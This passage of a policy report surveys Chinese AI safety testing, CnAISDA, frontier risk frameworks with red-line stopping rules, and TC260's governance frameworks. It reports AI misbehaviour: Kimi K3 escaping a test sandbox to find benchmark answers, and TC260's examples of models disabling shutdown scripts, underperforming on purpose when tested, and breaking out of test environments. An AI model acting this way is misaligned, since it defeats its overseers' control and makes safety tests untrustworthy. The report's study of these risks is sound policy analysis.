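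CAICT's choice of risks also limits what its tests can show about frontier safety. In its November 2025 report, it ranked risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it considered the risk very severe but unlikely in the near term, though it still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation. The report did not discuss chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear misuse, although CAICT's president had publicly stressed those dangers. CAICT observed that foreign tests focus more on frontier risks, while Chinese tests focus on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values.

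Lingua Sinica's *China Chatbot 26* makes the same observation as a criticism. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had argued that China cares about the same AI safety risks as the West. The newsletter replied that the CAC's tests are in substantial part about whether a model agrees with the Party's definition of safety. This criticism fits the content tests much better than the coding tests, which are a counterexample because a tool for breaking into computers is dangerous under anyone's definition.

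It may also fit a second benchmark under the same ministry. On 13 July 2026 the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, which MIIT leads, began recruiting companies and experts to help build one. The companies that help may later have to take the test themselves. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) lists six areas: content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. The centre plans to combine automated stress tests with human oversight and to cover 31 risks in five categories. The national standard for generative AI also lists 31 risks, so the centre probably intends to test models against that list, which omits loss of control. The centre justified the project by saying that current frameworks, which would seem to include CAICT's, do not meet complex governance needs.

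### A Chinese framework with a stopping rule

The idea of a threshold at which a developer must stop does exist in China, but outside the companies' promises. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. It covers seven areas:

- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical risks
- persuasion and manipulation
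- AI that carries out AI research without control
- strategic deception
- self-replication
- collusion between AI systems

Each area has two thresholds. The yellow line is an early warning, and the red line marks an unacceptable risk. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone, where the developer can deploy it normally and keep monitoring it. Between the yellow and red lines, the developer has to strengthen its safeguards and control who can use the model. Beyond the red line, the developer has to suspend development, deployment or both. CAICT left this last requirement out of the commitments that 17 companies had signed seven months earlier.

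The two organisations also used Inspect, evaluation software from Britain's AI Security Institute, to test Chinese and foreign models against the framework. They found that none had crossed a red line, though some were in the yellow zone. Elmgren and colleagues considered the work a significant step, because Chinese testers had previously paid little attention to strategic deception or to whether models could help with weapons of mass destruction, but still far less developed than comparable work in Britain and the United States.

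The framework is weak evidence of compliance, because the Shanghai AI Laboratory did not sign the alliance's commitments and the companies that did sign have no duty to use the framework's thresholds. However, it weakens one excuse for not publishing a framework, since Chinese companies have had a model in their own language and political setting since July 2025.

### What Concordia's monitoring found

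A single round of tests soon goes out of date, so Concordia AI also built the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which follows models from 15 developers over time. For each model it calculates a risk index in four fields: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. A higher index means more risk. *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* reports how far the highest index on record rose over a year, in results for the third quarter of 2025:

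| Field | Rise in the highest risk index |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | 50% |
| Biological | 38% |
| Cyberattacks | 31% |
| Chemical | 17% |

OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models kept low scores on the index throughout, although they were among the most capable, so the index must reflect safeguards as well as ability. In some fields, scores for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax spiked early and then fell, which suggests that those companies improved their safeguards even though they published no framework. This is some of the best evidence in their favour, because it comes from how their models behaved.

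By 2026 the results were more mixed. In its report on the first quarter, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control was not. It launched version 2.0 of the platform in Shanghai on 19 July, and in August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. The figures may be hard to compare directly because the platform changed between versions. If the rise is real, the models' abilities have grown faster than their safeguards, since better safeguards alone would have pushed the indices down.

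### Zhipu and Moonshot show more caution

Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but withheld the weights, the files that let anyone run and modify a model. According to Cornelißen (2026) in *GLM-5.3*, Zhipu said this was because the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned. Zhipu included the model's scores on tests of hacking ability in the accompanying documentation. The model scored 54.4 on one of these tests, ExploitBench, compared with 24.4 for its predecessor.

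Zhipu released the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August, after selected security partners had examined the model. According to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), the company said it had added two weeks of safety assessment because of the model's abilities. It had also trained the model to reject malicious tasks and built systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work. A researcher at Concordia AI, quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly citing safety as a reason to delay an open release.

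By the standard set out above, Zhipu did well to publish results on a severe risk by the time it released the weights, and to let outsiders test the model beforehand. But Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got round the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu and has an interest in showing that its own approach is safer.

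The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does not sell AI products, but it is not neutral about Chinese AI. In September it called Z.ai's GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) described the previous model's safeguards and security as "mixed". CAISI has also tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. Outsiders can test a model without the company's permission once its weights are public, so Chinese developers' preference for open models exposes them to scrutiny even if they never promised to allow it.

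Releasing the weights also makes mistakes permanent. Zhipu can screen requests on its own servers but not on copies that others run. Its licence requires a security review only from organisations that have annual revenue above 10 billion dollars and want to offer the model as a service. OpenAI and Anthropic chose lasting restrictions instead. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that both require organisations to register before they can use the models most capable of exploiting security flaws. Zhipu has not published a framework, so outsiders cannot tell what finding would have led it to keep the weights private for longer than two weeks.

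Moonshot went further in October by removing cyber-related data from the text used to train Kimi K3.1 Pro and from the simulated tasks on which the model practised, while keeping its general programming skills. The company said it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*). This safeguard is harder to undo than a refusal, because the user of a downloaded copy would have to teach the model what it never learned.

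The cuts had a modest effect. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the released model solved 81 per cent of tasks, compared with 90.5 per cent for a version without the cuts. Kimi K3 had solved only 33.3 per cent, so the released model was still far better at hacking than the one it replaced. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 per cent by Moonshot's count. Moonshot could therefore say that its model was no more dangerous than the most dangerous open model already available. But a limit based on rivals' models rises whenever one of them releases a stronger one.

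The alliance's commitments are an unlikely explanation for Moonshot's decision, since the company had not signed them. State pressure is another possible explanation. A week before the announcement, China published draft export controls that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict AI tools for finding vulnerabilities. Developers choose training data well before release, so Moonshot probably made its decision before the draft appeared, though it may have known what was coming. The company had also been embarrassed in August, when Kimi K3 escaped from an isolated test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online.

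### The same test for Western companies

Western companies have done much better at publishing frameworks. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least 12 companies with one, more than twice as many as at the start of the year. All 12 companies on METR's list are among the 20 Seoul signatories. The other eight include the three Chinese signatories, but also Mistral, the leading French developer. Elmgren and colleagues called compliance around the world "patchy".

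Many of the published frameworks are weak on the most important points. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every company below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. The companies often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. On loss of control, they typically described research they hoped to do rather than safeguards they had.

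The July 2026 safety index scores the companies from 0 to 4.3, so readers can compare them directly. Seven experts, including Zeng Yi of Renmin University in Beijing, did the grading. The institute gave them background on Chinese regulation so that they would not judge Chinese companies only by Western habits of disclosure.

| Company | Overall | Score | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Current harms |
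|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D- |
| Zhipu | D- | 0.88 | F | D- | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | D- | C- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F |

Zhipu and DeepSeek had each received a D overall six months earlier. All three Chinese companies failed on risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous abilities and access for outside testers. Zhipu and Alibaba did better than Meta and xAI on current harms, a category that combines safety benchmarks with real incidents. The grades are based on evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026, so they do not take into account Zhipu's staged release of GLM-5.3.

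Western companies' lead over Chinese ones is smallest on the promise to pause if a model approaches a red line, which is also the biggest difference between the Seoul and Chinese commitments. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do, which resembles Moonshot's limit on hacking ability. One reviewer said Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". The four companies had promised more than the Chinese signatories did, and because their frameworks are public, outsiders could see the change.

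Outside testing is incomplete in the West as well. The index found that almost no company obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests, and that some paid their testers. No company had run a controlled trial on its flagship model to measure how much the model would help people cause serious harm. Only OpenAI disclosed how outside testing related to its internal use of a model, and it completed that testing only after a period of broad internal use.

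## Does China have an AI safety institute?

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) presents itself abroad as China's AI safety institute, but it does not test AI models. It is a network of eight universities, laboratories and think tanks, and in October 2025 it still had no dedicated staff and no budget of its own. Some of its members test frontier models separately, under their own names. CnAISDA's main job is to give foreign institutes a Chinese counterpart to talk to.

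### What kind of body it is

CnAISDA debuted on 11 February 2025 at an official side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris, the third in the series that began at Bletchley Park. Xue Lan, who heads Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, chaired the event. He introduced CnAISDA as China's equivalent of an AI safety institute, which would represent China in dealings with such institutes worldwide. His institute's account, *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), lists speakers from CAICT and an industry ministry laboratory, along with two foreigners known for warning about advanced AI, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Duncan Cass-Beggs of a Canadian think tank.

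The members are:

- **Universities:** Tsinghua and Peking.
- **Research institutes:** the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.
- **Think tanks under the industry ministry:** CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID).

Unlike the other members, CCID has done little work on AI. It provides support services to more than twenty organisations, including the semiconductor industry's association. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may do the same for CnAISDA, or may be there to speak for industrial development among members who care more about safety.

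The best-known person in the network is Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize. He told the 2024 World AI Conference that people had found a way to create a far more powerful species, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Xue Lan advises the State Council, China's cabinet, and chaired the committee that in 2021 asked developers to keep AI under human control. Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, has been CnAISDA's main public advocate, although its website did not list her. Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences when the network was founded, has warned the UN Security Council that advanced AI might cause human extinction.

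The body's Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, means "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". The English name replaces "network" with "association" and puts safety before development. Singer and colleagues think the different word order may suit different audiences, since foreign institutes want to hear about safety while the Party's priority at home is growth. "Association" may also have helped avoid confusion with the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which China had not joined. The founders did not settle on one name at once. Fu Ying called it a "Network" in an English newspaper article, and the Tsinghua institute used both word orders in one announcement.

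"Network" is a more accurate word than "association", which would lead an English reader to expect officers and an office. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit*, written by someone who attended side events there, found no secretariat or executive body. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), from a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, reported that the website named ten "experts" but no director. The address and telephone number are Tsinghua's. The website was only in English, and Elmgren and colleagues found that it still had no Chinese version eight months after the launch, which suggests that the body was not meant to supervise or even advise Chinese developers.

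It is not formally part of the government, but its legal status is otherwise unclear. The Tsinghua institute wrote at the launch that the members had set it up with the Chinese government's support. No official confirmed this in public until July 2025, when Concordia AI noted that Huo Fupeng, who directs a centre at the NDRC, its reported sponsor, had become the first to do so. Neither statement specified whether "support" meant money, a formal mandate or just permission.

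### How rival bids ended in a coalition

Singer and colleagues give the fullest account of how CnAISDA came about, based on dozens of interviews. A few Chinese scientists had worried about catastrophic risks from AI since the late 2010s. When Britain and the United States announced their institutes in November 2023, these scientists and their allies in policy circles had a model to copy and a reason to act quickly, because the new institutes would want to deal with similar institutes.

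The idea of a Chinese AI safety institute came up publicly in June 2024 at BAAI's annual conference in Beijing, where several Chinese panellists responded warmly to Tegmark's remarks about the possibility. In July, many observers took the Third Plenum's call for a system to supervise AI *anquan* as a hint that China would soon have an institute with domestic duties, including testing frontier models.

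Several groups then competed for the role. Zeng Yi had announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June, and in September he presented a slide at the United Nations about a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". He also came to lead a Beijing institute for AI safety and governance, which works for the city. A group with a similar name started in Shanghai in July. Websites also appeared claiming to represent a Chinese institute. One had the same Chinese name that CnAISDA later used, but it listed no people or organisations.

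Months passed without an official announcement. When the international network of institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024, Elmgren and Guest were still asking in *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* who could speak for China. Some Chinese experts attended meetings there as individuals. DigiChina could not establish whether the organisers had excluded China, whether Chinese agencies were still arguing, or whether officials feared the embarrassment of founding an institute and then not being invited.

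The solution was a coalition, CnAISDA, that included nearly every contender. Neither the Beijing institute nor the Shanghai group is on the list of members, but Zeng Yi appears on CnAISDA's website, and his employer at the Academy of Sciences is a member. Singer and colleagues argue that a coalition let the government avoid choosing a winner and decide later who should regulate frontier AI. Canada, France and India had also set a precedent by spreading the work across existing organisations. France and India had announced their arrangements only weeks before the Paris summit.

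Geopolitechs suspects instead that no Chinese institution had a clear lead on AI safety and that the government either had not decided what it wanted or preferred to leave things as they were. The two accounts differ mainly in how much planning they assume. If the network had been a stopgap, the government might have replaced it with something more permanent by now, but the Tsinghua institute still described the same arrangement in July 2026. That makes a deliberate choice somewhat more likely, though the government could also have remained undecided for those eighteen months.

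### Comparison with the British and American institutes

Britain and the United States created their institutes as new bodies inside government. Britain's is now called the AI Security Institute. The American one, which is part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025.

| Function | CnAISDA | UK AI Security Institute | US CAISI |
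|---|---|---|---|
| Own testing staff | None known | Yes; over 100 full-time staff in all (2025) | Yes |
| Access to models before release | None known | Yes, with developers' cooperation | Yes, under voluntary agreements |
| Published evaluations | None of its own | Yes | Yes, with a reported pause in June 2026 |
| Power to speak for the government | Claims to represent China towards foreign institutes; cannot negotiate | Part of the government | Part of the government, but does not lead diplomacy |

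CnAISDA falls furthest short of the British institute in staff and money. Singer and colleagues put the British institute's budget at £50 million a year. CnAISDA relies on people who already have demanding jobs, such as running a university department or a national laboratory. They have enough time to organise a conference, but not to test each new model as it comes out.

**Access to models** is harder to compare, because the American institute, CAISI, has less power than its reputation suggests. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI*, CAISI may test advanced models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI, but only under voluntary arrangements, and it cannot stop a release. When the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model in 2026, it used the Commerce Department's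 export controls.

In China, the CAC can require companies to submit models for testing before release, but CnAISDA has no part in that testing. The Asia Society believes the network is on good terms with the leading Chinese developers, but sees no sign that its experts work as closely with them as CAISI's testers do with American developers.

CnAISDA's members have the technical skill that the network itself lacks. The strongest is probably the Shanghai AI Laboratory. It runs OpenCompass, a system that scores models on hundreds of benchmarks, and it tested 18 leading models for the risk framework it wrote with Concordia AI. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of the Shanghai conference written with Graylin and colleagues, the technology analyst Paul Triolo points out that the laboratory trains large models itself, so its staff know how to examine a model's internal workings as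 well as its answers. Training models also makes it a poor referee, because it would be judging competitors. Triolo found little public evidence that it could demand an unreleased model from Alibaba or DeepSeek, or that a bad result would affect a regulator's decision.

Triolo nevertheless thinks foreigners may be wrong to keep asking where China's safety institute is. In his view, the Chinese government is dividing the work among specialised bodies, as it has done for semiconductors and quantum technology. Shanghai builds much of the testing infrastructure, while researchers in Beijing work out which risks to test for and how rules should address them.

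Triolo is right that looking for a single agency would lead an observer to underestimate what Chinese researchers can do. But the British institute is valuable because its staff can report a dangerous ability they find directly to the developer and to ministers. In China, different organisations handle these steps, and no public rule obliges one to act on what another finds. Triolo concludes that China has yet to combine its strengths into a trusted national body for independent testing.

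In China, CnAISDA's members **publish evaluations** under their own names, not CnAISDA's, as with CAICT's tests of coding models and the Shanghai laboratory's risk report. A government agency can also lose its freedom to publish. American officials reportedly told CAISI in June 2026 to stop releasing evaluation reports while they implemented a new executive order, although by September it was publicly assessing Z.ai's GLM-5.3. In April, the White House had forced out CAISI's new head after four days because he used to work for Anthropic.

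CnAISDA's description of itself could mislead readers about its **authority to speak for the government**. It says it represents China, but only in conversations with other safety institutes. At the 2024 talks with the United States, the science ministry, the NDRC, the CAC and the industry ministry supported the foreign ministry, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Sheehan expects either the NDRC or the foreign ministry's arms control department to lead the delegation at the new talks.

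CnAISDA's experts may still influence what the diplomats say. The Asia Society notes that the foreign ministry lacks technical staff and relies heavily on outside advisers, including the Tsinghua institute, where Xue Lan is dean and Fu Ying is honorary dean. If a foreign official persuades Xue and Fu, the argument has a fair chance of reaching the ministry, but their agreement does not mean that the Chinese government agrees.

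### What it has done since Paris

At its launch, CnAISDA circulated an appeal with six proposals. Its members wanted the United Nations at the centre. They also wanted safety institutes to share what they learn, so that governments know about the most advanced systems and can stop dangerous models from spreading. Other proposals included an international panel of experts to identify risks, shared testing platforms, and help for countries with less AI of their own.

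In the English version of this appeal, the members want to "set early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. In the Chinese version, they call only for early warnings (进行预警) about such systems and do not mention thresholds. Without thresholds, the decision to issue a warning can be left to someone's judgement. Foreign readers who cite the English version may therefore be crediting CnAISDA with a firmer position than it took in Chinese.

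Its first major public activity after Paris was a three-hour plenary session on development and safety at the World AI Conference on 26 July 2025. According to Concordia AI, this was the first of the conference's main forums or plenaries to focus explicitly on safety. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI, spoke there alongside Yao, Xue Lan and an executive vice-mayor of Shanghai. CAICT also presented the revised company commitments at the session.

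Elmgren and colleagues saw some value in CnAISDA's panels at the conference. Speakers discussed technical verification (ways for one country to check that another is keeping an AI agreement) and the dangers of many AI agents acting at once. Many in the audience had probably never heard of these ideas. But the three researchers concluded in October 2025 that CnAISDA had done little of substance to reduce risks that could affect the whole world.

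CnAISDA held its next documented event, a smaller and more technical one, on 18 July 2026, during that year's conference. It was a closed-door evening dialogue on frontier AI and critical infrastructure with more than 70 participants, including members of delegations from Britain, the United States, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea and India, and science officials from foreign embassies. *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026), the source for this account, is a summary by the Tsinghua institute, one of the event's co-hosts.

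Yao opened by warning of misuse, loss of control over AI systems that work on long tasks, and "cognitive erosion", a term not defined in the summary. He also presented his Tsinghua team's work on automating the evaluation of frontier models. Xue Lan spoke about how to assess a country's AI capability. A researcher from the Shanghai AI Laboratory introduced a "Safety Capability Maturity Model". Such models usually grade how well an organisation manages something, in this case AI safety. Participants then discussed whether countries could recognise each other's safety standards and what role safety institutes should play.

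Working institutes discuss these subjects with each other, and the evening was more specific than the appeal in Paris. But the hosts announced no agreement, shared test or date for another meeting. Their summary also gives no example of critical infrastructure, although it was in the event's title. CnAISDA does not appear to have made any event, report or test of its own public since then. Individuals have been more active than the network. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2026, for example, Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks, according to Concordia AI.

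### Testing with foreign institutes

CnAISDA has no public record of testing a model with a foreign institute, whereas the British and American institutes have jointly tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Some of its members have had more contact with Chinese organisations. Singapore has worked with BAAI on red-teaming. The British institute has approached Chinese organisations, but Singer and colleagues report no resulting joint tests. The Shanghai AI Laboratory uses Britain's Inspect software, which makes Chinese and British results easier to compare, but this is not joint work because anyone can download the software.

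Politics explains part of the gap. In March 2025 the United States put BAAI on its Entity List, which stops American organisations from trading with it or transferring technology to it. The listing does not forbid conversation, but Elmgren and colleagues expected it to discourage contact, because conversation in a technical field is hard to separate from technology transfer. BAAI is one of the members with the most foreign contacts. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a survey by the American think tank IAPS, notes BAAI's close involvement in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between mainly Chinese and Western scientists.

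The two governments also disagree about what joint work would involve. Chinese researchers argue that they cannot assess a model's safety without access to it. In Washington this can sound like a request for sensitive technology. The Asia Society's analysts write that US officials, including those at CAISI, have so far not engaged seriously with China's safety community.

CnAISDA's design is also an obstacle to joint testing. A foreign institute that wants to run a joint test needs engineers, computers and someone who can sign an agreement, and it would have to go to one of CnAISDA's members for all of these. American testers have less reason to make the effort, since they can already examine China's open models on their own.

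### Will WAICO take its place?

On 16 July 2026, two days before CnAISDA's closed-door dialogue in the same city, 29 countries signed the agreement founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). WAICO has a treaty, a permanent headquarters and Xi Jinping's personal backing, all of which CnAISDA lacks. Chinese officials and scholars have limited time for foreign visitors, so CnAISDA, the older and weaker body, could gradually become inactive without anyone deciding to close it.

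Some overlap between CnAISDA and WAICO supports this view. CnAISDA's appeal in Paris included help for developing countries, which WAICO has made its main business. A commentary published by CEIAS, a Central European institute for Asian studies, suggests that WAICO could also encourage stricter safety testing of Chinese and other models, which would bring it closer to CnAISDA's field.

For now, though, CnAISDA and WAICO do different work with different partners. Graylin, who also attended the 2026 conference, describes WAICO as an infrastructure and capacity-building initiative for developing countries. The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University, which co-hosted CnAISDA's dialogue, likewise emphasises a stronger voice for those countries and 5,000 training places. No major Western democracy was among WAICO's founders, so the British and American institutes would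 not meet Chinese experts there, but they could at CnAISDA's event, which members of British and American delegations attended. WAICO was also still settling its leadership and governance in August, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), so it was not ready to take over technical work.

The greater threat to CnAISDA's role may come from its own members. In DigiChina's *Forum* on the 2026 conference, Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China predicted that the government would probably increase pre-release testing of what models can do. A laboratory with engineers is a more obvious choice to run those tests than a network without them. The Asia Society expects that talks with the United States could also lead China to concentrate frontier model testing in a few members with real authority, which its analysts would welcome. Foreign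 institutes would then have a Chinese partner able to run tests with them, and would have less need for CnAISDA's introductions.

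## How do Chinese committees write AI safety standards?

TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, is China's main body for AI safety standards. Most of its standards are formally optional, but companies have to take them into account when they register a generative AI service with the CAC. Since 2024 the committee has also published a yearly AI Safety Governance Framework, which is guidance, not law. The first two versions described loss of control as a future danger. The third, from September 2026, also lists things that models have already done. The head of the committee's AI safety group wants countries to explore recognising each other's test results, but no government has announced an agreement with China to do so.

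### From a proposal to a national standard

The Standardization Administration of China, a government agency, sets up technical committees such as TC260 and approves their members. The CAC guides TC260's work on AI. A recommended national standard normally goes through five steps:

1. A member of a working group, such as a company, a laboratory or a ministry's research institute, proposes a standard.
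2. The working group discusses it, and TC260 sends the proposals it supports to the Standardization Administration, which decides whether to add them to the national plan.
3. A drafting team writes the text, and TC260 publishes it for comment.
4. The team revises the draft, and experts on the committee review it.
5. The Standardization Administration approves the standard, gives it a number and sets the date on which it takes effect.

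Mandatory standards have the prefix GB, and companies may not sell products or services that fail to meet them. Recommended standards have the prefix GB/T, and the state only encourages companies to follow them. The 2025 standard on labeling AI-generated content is mandatory, while the generative AI standard with the list of 31 risks is recommended.

The generative AI standard shows how a recommended text can be binding in practice. TC260 first issued its requirements in February 2024 as TC260-003, a technical document that ranks below a national standard. Companies already had to register a chatbot with the CAC and submit a safety assessment before offering it to the public, and TC260-003 set out what to assess. When the national standard came into force in November 2025, developers had been using an earlier version for more than a year and a half. A company could still propose another method,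 but it would have to persuade the regulator that its method was as good.

TC260's secretariat can also act faster by issuing "practice guides", which explain how to apply laws and standards or respond to recent incidents, without waiting for the Standardization Administration to approve a national standard. A draft guide from January 2026, on the safe use of AI applications, lists 22 organisations that helped write it. Six are technology companies: Volcano Engine, Kuaishou, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, Xiaomi and Ant. They are outnumbered by organisations that will regulate or buy their products. The other sixteen contributors are state bodies, state-backed laboratories or state-owned banks, including data centres under the health, education and emergency management authorities.

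### The working group on AI safety

TC260 used to handle AI safety in a special group for emerging technologies, which also covered quantum computing. On 20 March 2026 it announced a separate AI safety working group, WG9. AI Safety in China lists its leaders:

- **Chair:** Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory.
- **Vice-chairs:** Zhang Zhen of CNCERT, the national cybersecurity emergency response team; Wei Kai of CAICT; Sheng Xiaobao of the Ministry of Public Security's Third Research Institute; and Hou Yuanwei of the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center.

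Three of the four vice-chairs come from organisations that deal with cyberattacks, policing or the security of information systems. Only the fourth, Wei Kai, comes from a body whose ministry promotes the AI industry. None of the four organisations focuses mainly on whether an advanced model might deceive or escape its operators. Zhou's laboratory does, as shown by the risk framework it co-wrote, which includes a stopping rule. At WG9's first meeting on 31 March, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance".

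The group's early priorities are closer to the vice-chairs' usual work. On 4 April TC260 published six for 2026:

- classifying and grading the security of AI applications
- assessing how mature an organisation's AI security is
- the security of AI services that imitate people
- agent safety
- safety guardrails
- data security and the protection of personal information

*Anquan* means both safety and security, so the six subjects show the balance between the two better than the English wording does. Two of them, agents and guardrails, could cover loss of control, but none is specifically about it or about models that could help someone make a weapon. WG9 seems likely to start with problems that companies and regulators already face, while its chair pushes for attention to more extreme ones. Zhou's laboratory also works on the more routine items, judging by the maturity model it presented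 at CnAISDA's July dialogue.

More than 350 people from over 200 organisations attended WG9's second plenary in Shanghai on 12 and 13 May, where they discussed 16 proposed national standards, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). Most of the steps towards turning these proposals into national standards still lay ahead. WG9's members include organisations other than state bodies and large companies. Concordia AI, which focuses on frontier risk, announced in AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* that it had joined and so has a place in the discussions. One of the best English-language sources on WG9 therefore comes from a member.

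### Loss of control in three versions of the framework

TC260 released the first AI Safety Governance Framework on 9 September 2024. SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) reproduces the committee's own English text and describes the framework's purpose as carrying out the Global AI Governance Initiative. The drafters wrote that they could not rule out a future AI that acquired outside resources on its own, copied itself, became self-aware and sought power, and so competed with humans for control. AI Safety in China considered the framework's treatment of frontier risks "substantial". But the warning concerned a distant possibility, and the framework did not yet have a system for grading risks.

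Version 2.0 of the framework followed on 15 September 2025. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) compares the two versions and reports that the new one describes how an AI system might make a sudden, unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, then gather resources, copy itself and seek power. TC260 also added a principle on trustworthy application and preventing loss of control. China Daily reported that Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, called the change a "major leap" in the thinking behind the framework. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025), Sheehan and Singer also saw growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models.

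The advice also became more practical. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, version 2.0 contains more than 30 measures for the different stages of an AI system's life. They include kill switches to shut a system down and ways to return to an earlier version of a model. These are sensible precautions for a system that runs on its operator's computers, but they would help much less in TC260's own scenario, where the system has already copied itself elsewhere.

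TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published in Chinese and English on 14 September 2026, now treats part of the problem as a current risk rather than a future one. It lists "behaviour that departs from expectations" among the ordinary weaknesses of models, next to hallucination. According to the framework, a model may break rules, take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, and get round its safeguards to complete a task. The model may even deceive its testers, hide what it can do or refuse a user's instructions.

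A box in the text gives three examples from industry reports, without naming the models:

- After an order to shut down, some models changed or disabled the shutdown script and carried on with the task.
- Some models recognised that they were being tested, then performed worse on purpose or concealed what they had done.
- In order to score better on a test, models used flaws in their test environment to escape from it and break into real systems outside.

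The first example is directly relevant to the kill switches in version 2.0, because a switch is of little use if the model can disable it. TC260 writes that such behaviour raises new problems for controlling and interrupting AI and for the validity of safety tests.

The drafters still include the longer-term danger that AI may "even" escape human control, which they place among the wider effects of AI on society. In the preface they go further than before, observing that AI already shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating pace. They call for attention and vigilance over whether its speed and direction will exceed what people can foresee and control.

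The principle on loss of control now specifically addresses agents. TC260 wants laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency response to keep AI always under human control. It would grade risks by where people use a system, how intelligent the system is and how widely it has spread, and match the safeguards to the grade. An appendix sets out a separate risk management framework for agents. TC260 also proposes studying common rules for catastrophic risks. The principle itself does not set a level of risk at which a developer should stop, and neither did the companies' commitments.

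Under version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, companies have the main responsibility and should build safety into every stage from design to retirement. Government departments write rules and standards and monitor the results. In *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report by China National Radio's website, 央广网, Li Yangchun describes three layers of checking: companies assess themselves, third parties verify the assessments, and regulators carry out spot checks. Li works at the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped draft the framework. Tang Ning of a cybersecurity industry alliance adds that industry bodies can circulate incident reports and turn members' experience into standards.

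Some of these checks don't exist yet. Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC technical centre that also worked on version 3.0, told the same reporters that China urgently needs regular professional tests for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak guardrails. These problems are more basic than models hiding their abilities from testers.

| | 1.0 (2024) | 2.0 (2025) | 3.0 (2026) |
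|---|---|---|---|
| The risk | A future AI that seeks power and competes with humans for control | The same danger, after a sudden leap in intelligence | Rule-breaking, deception and resistance to shutdown now; escape from human control later |
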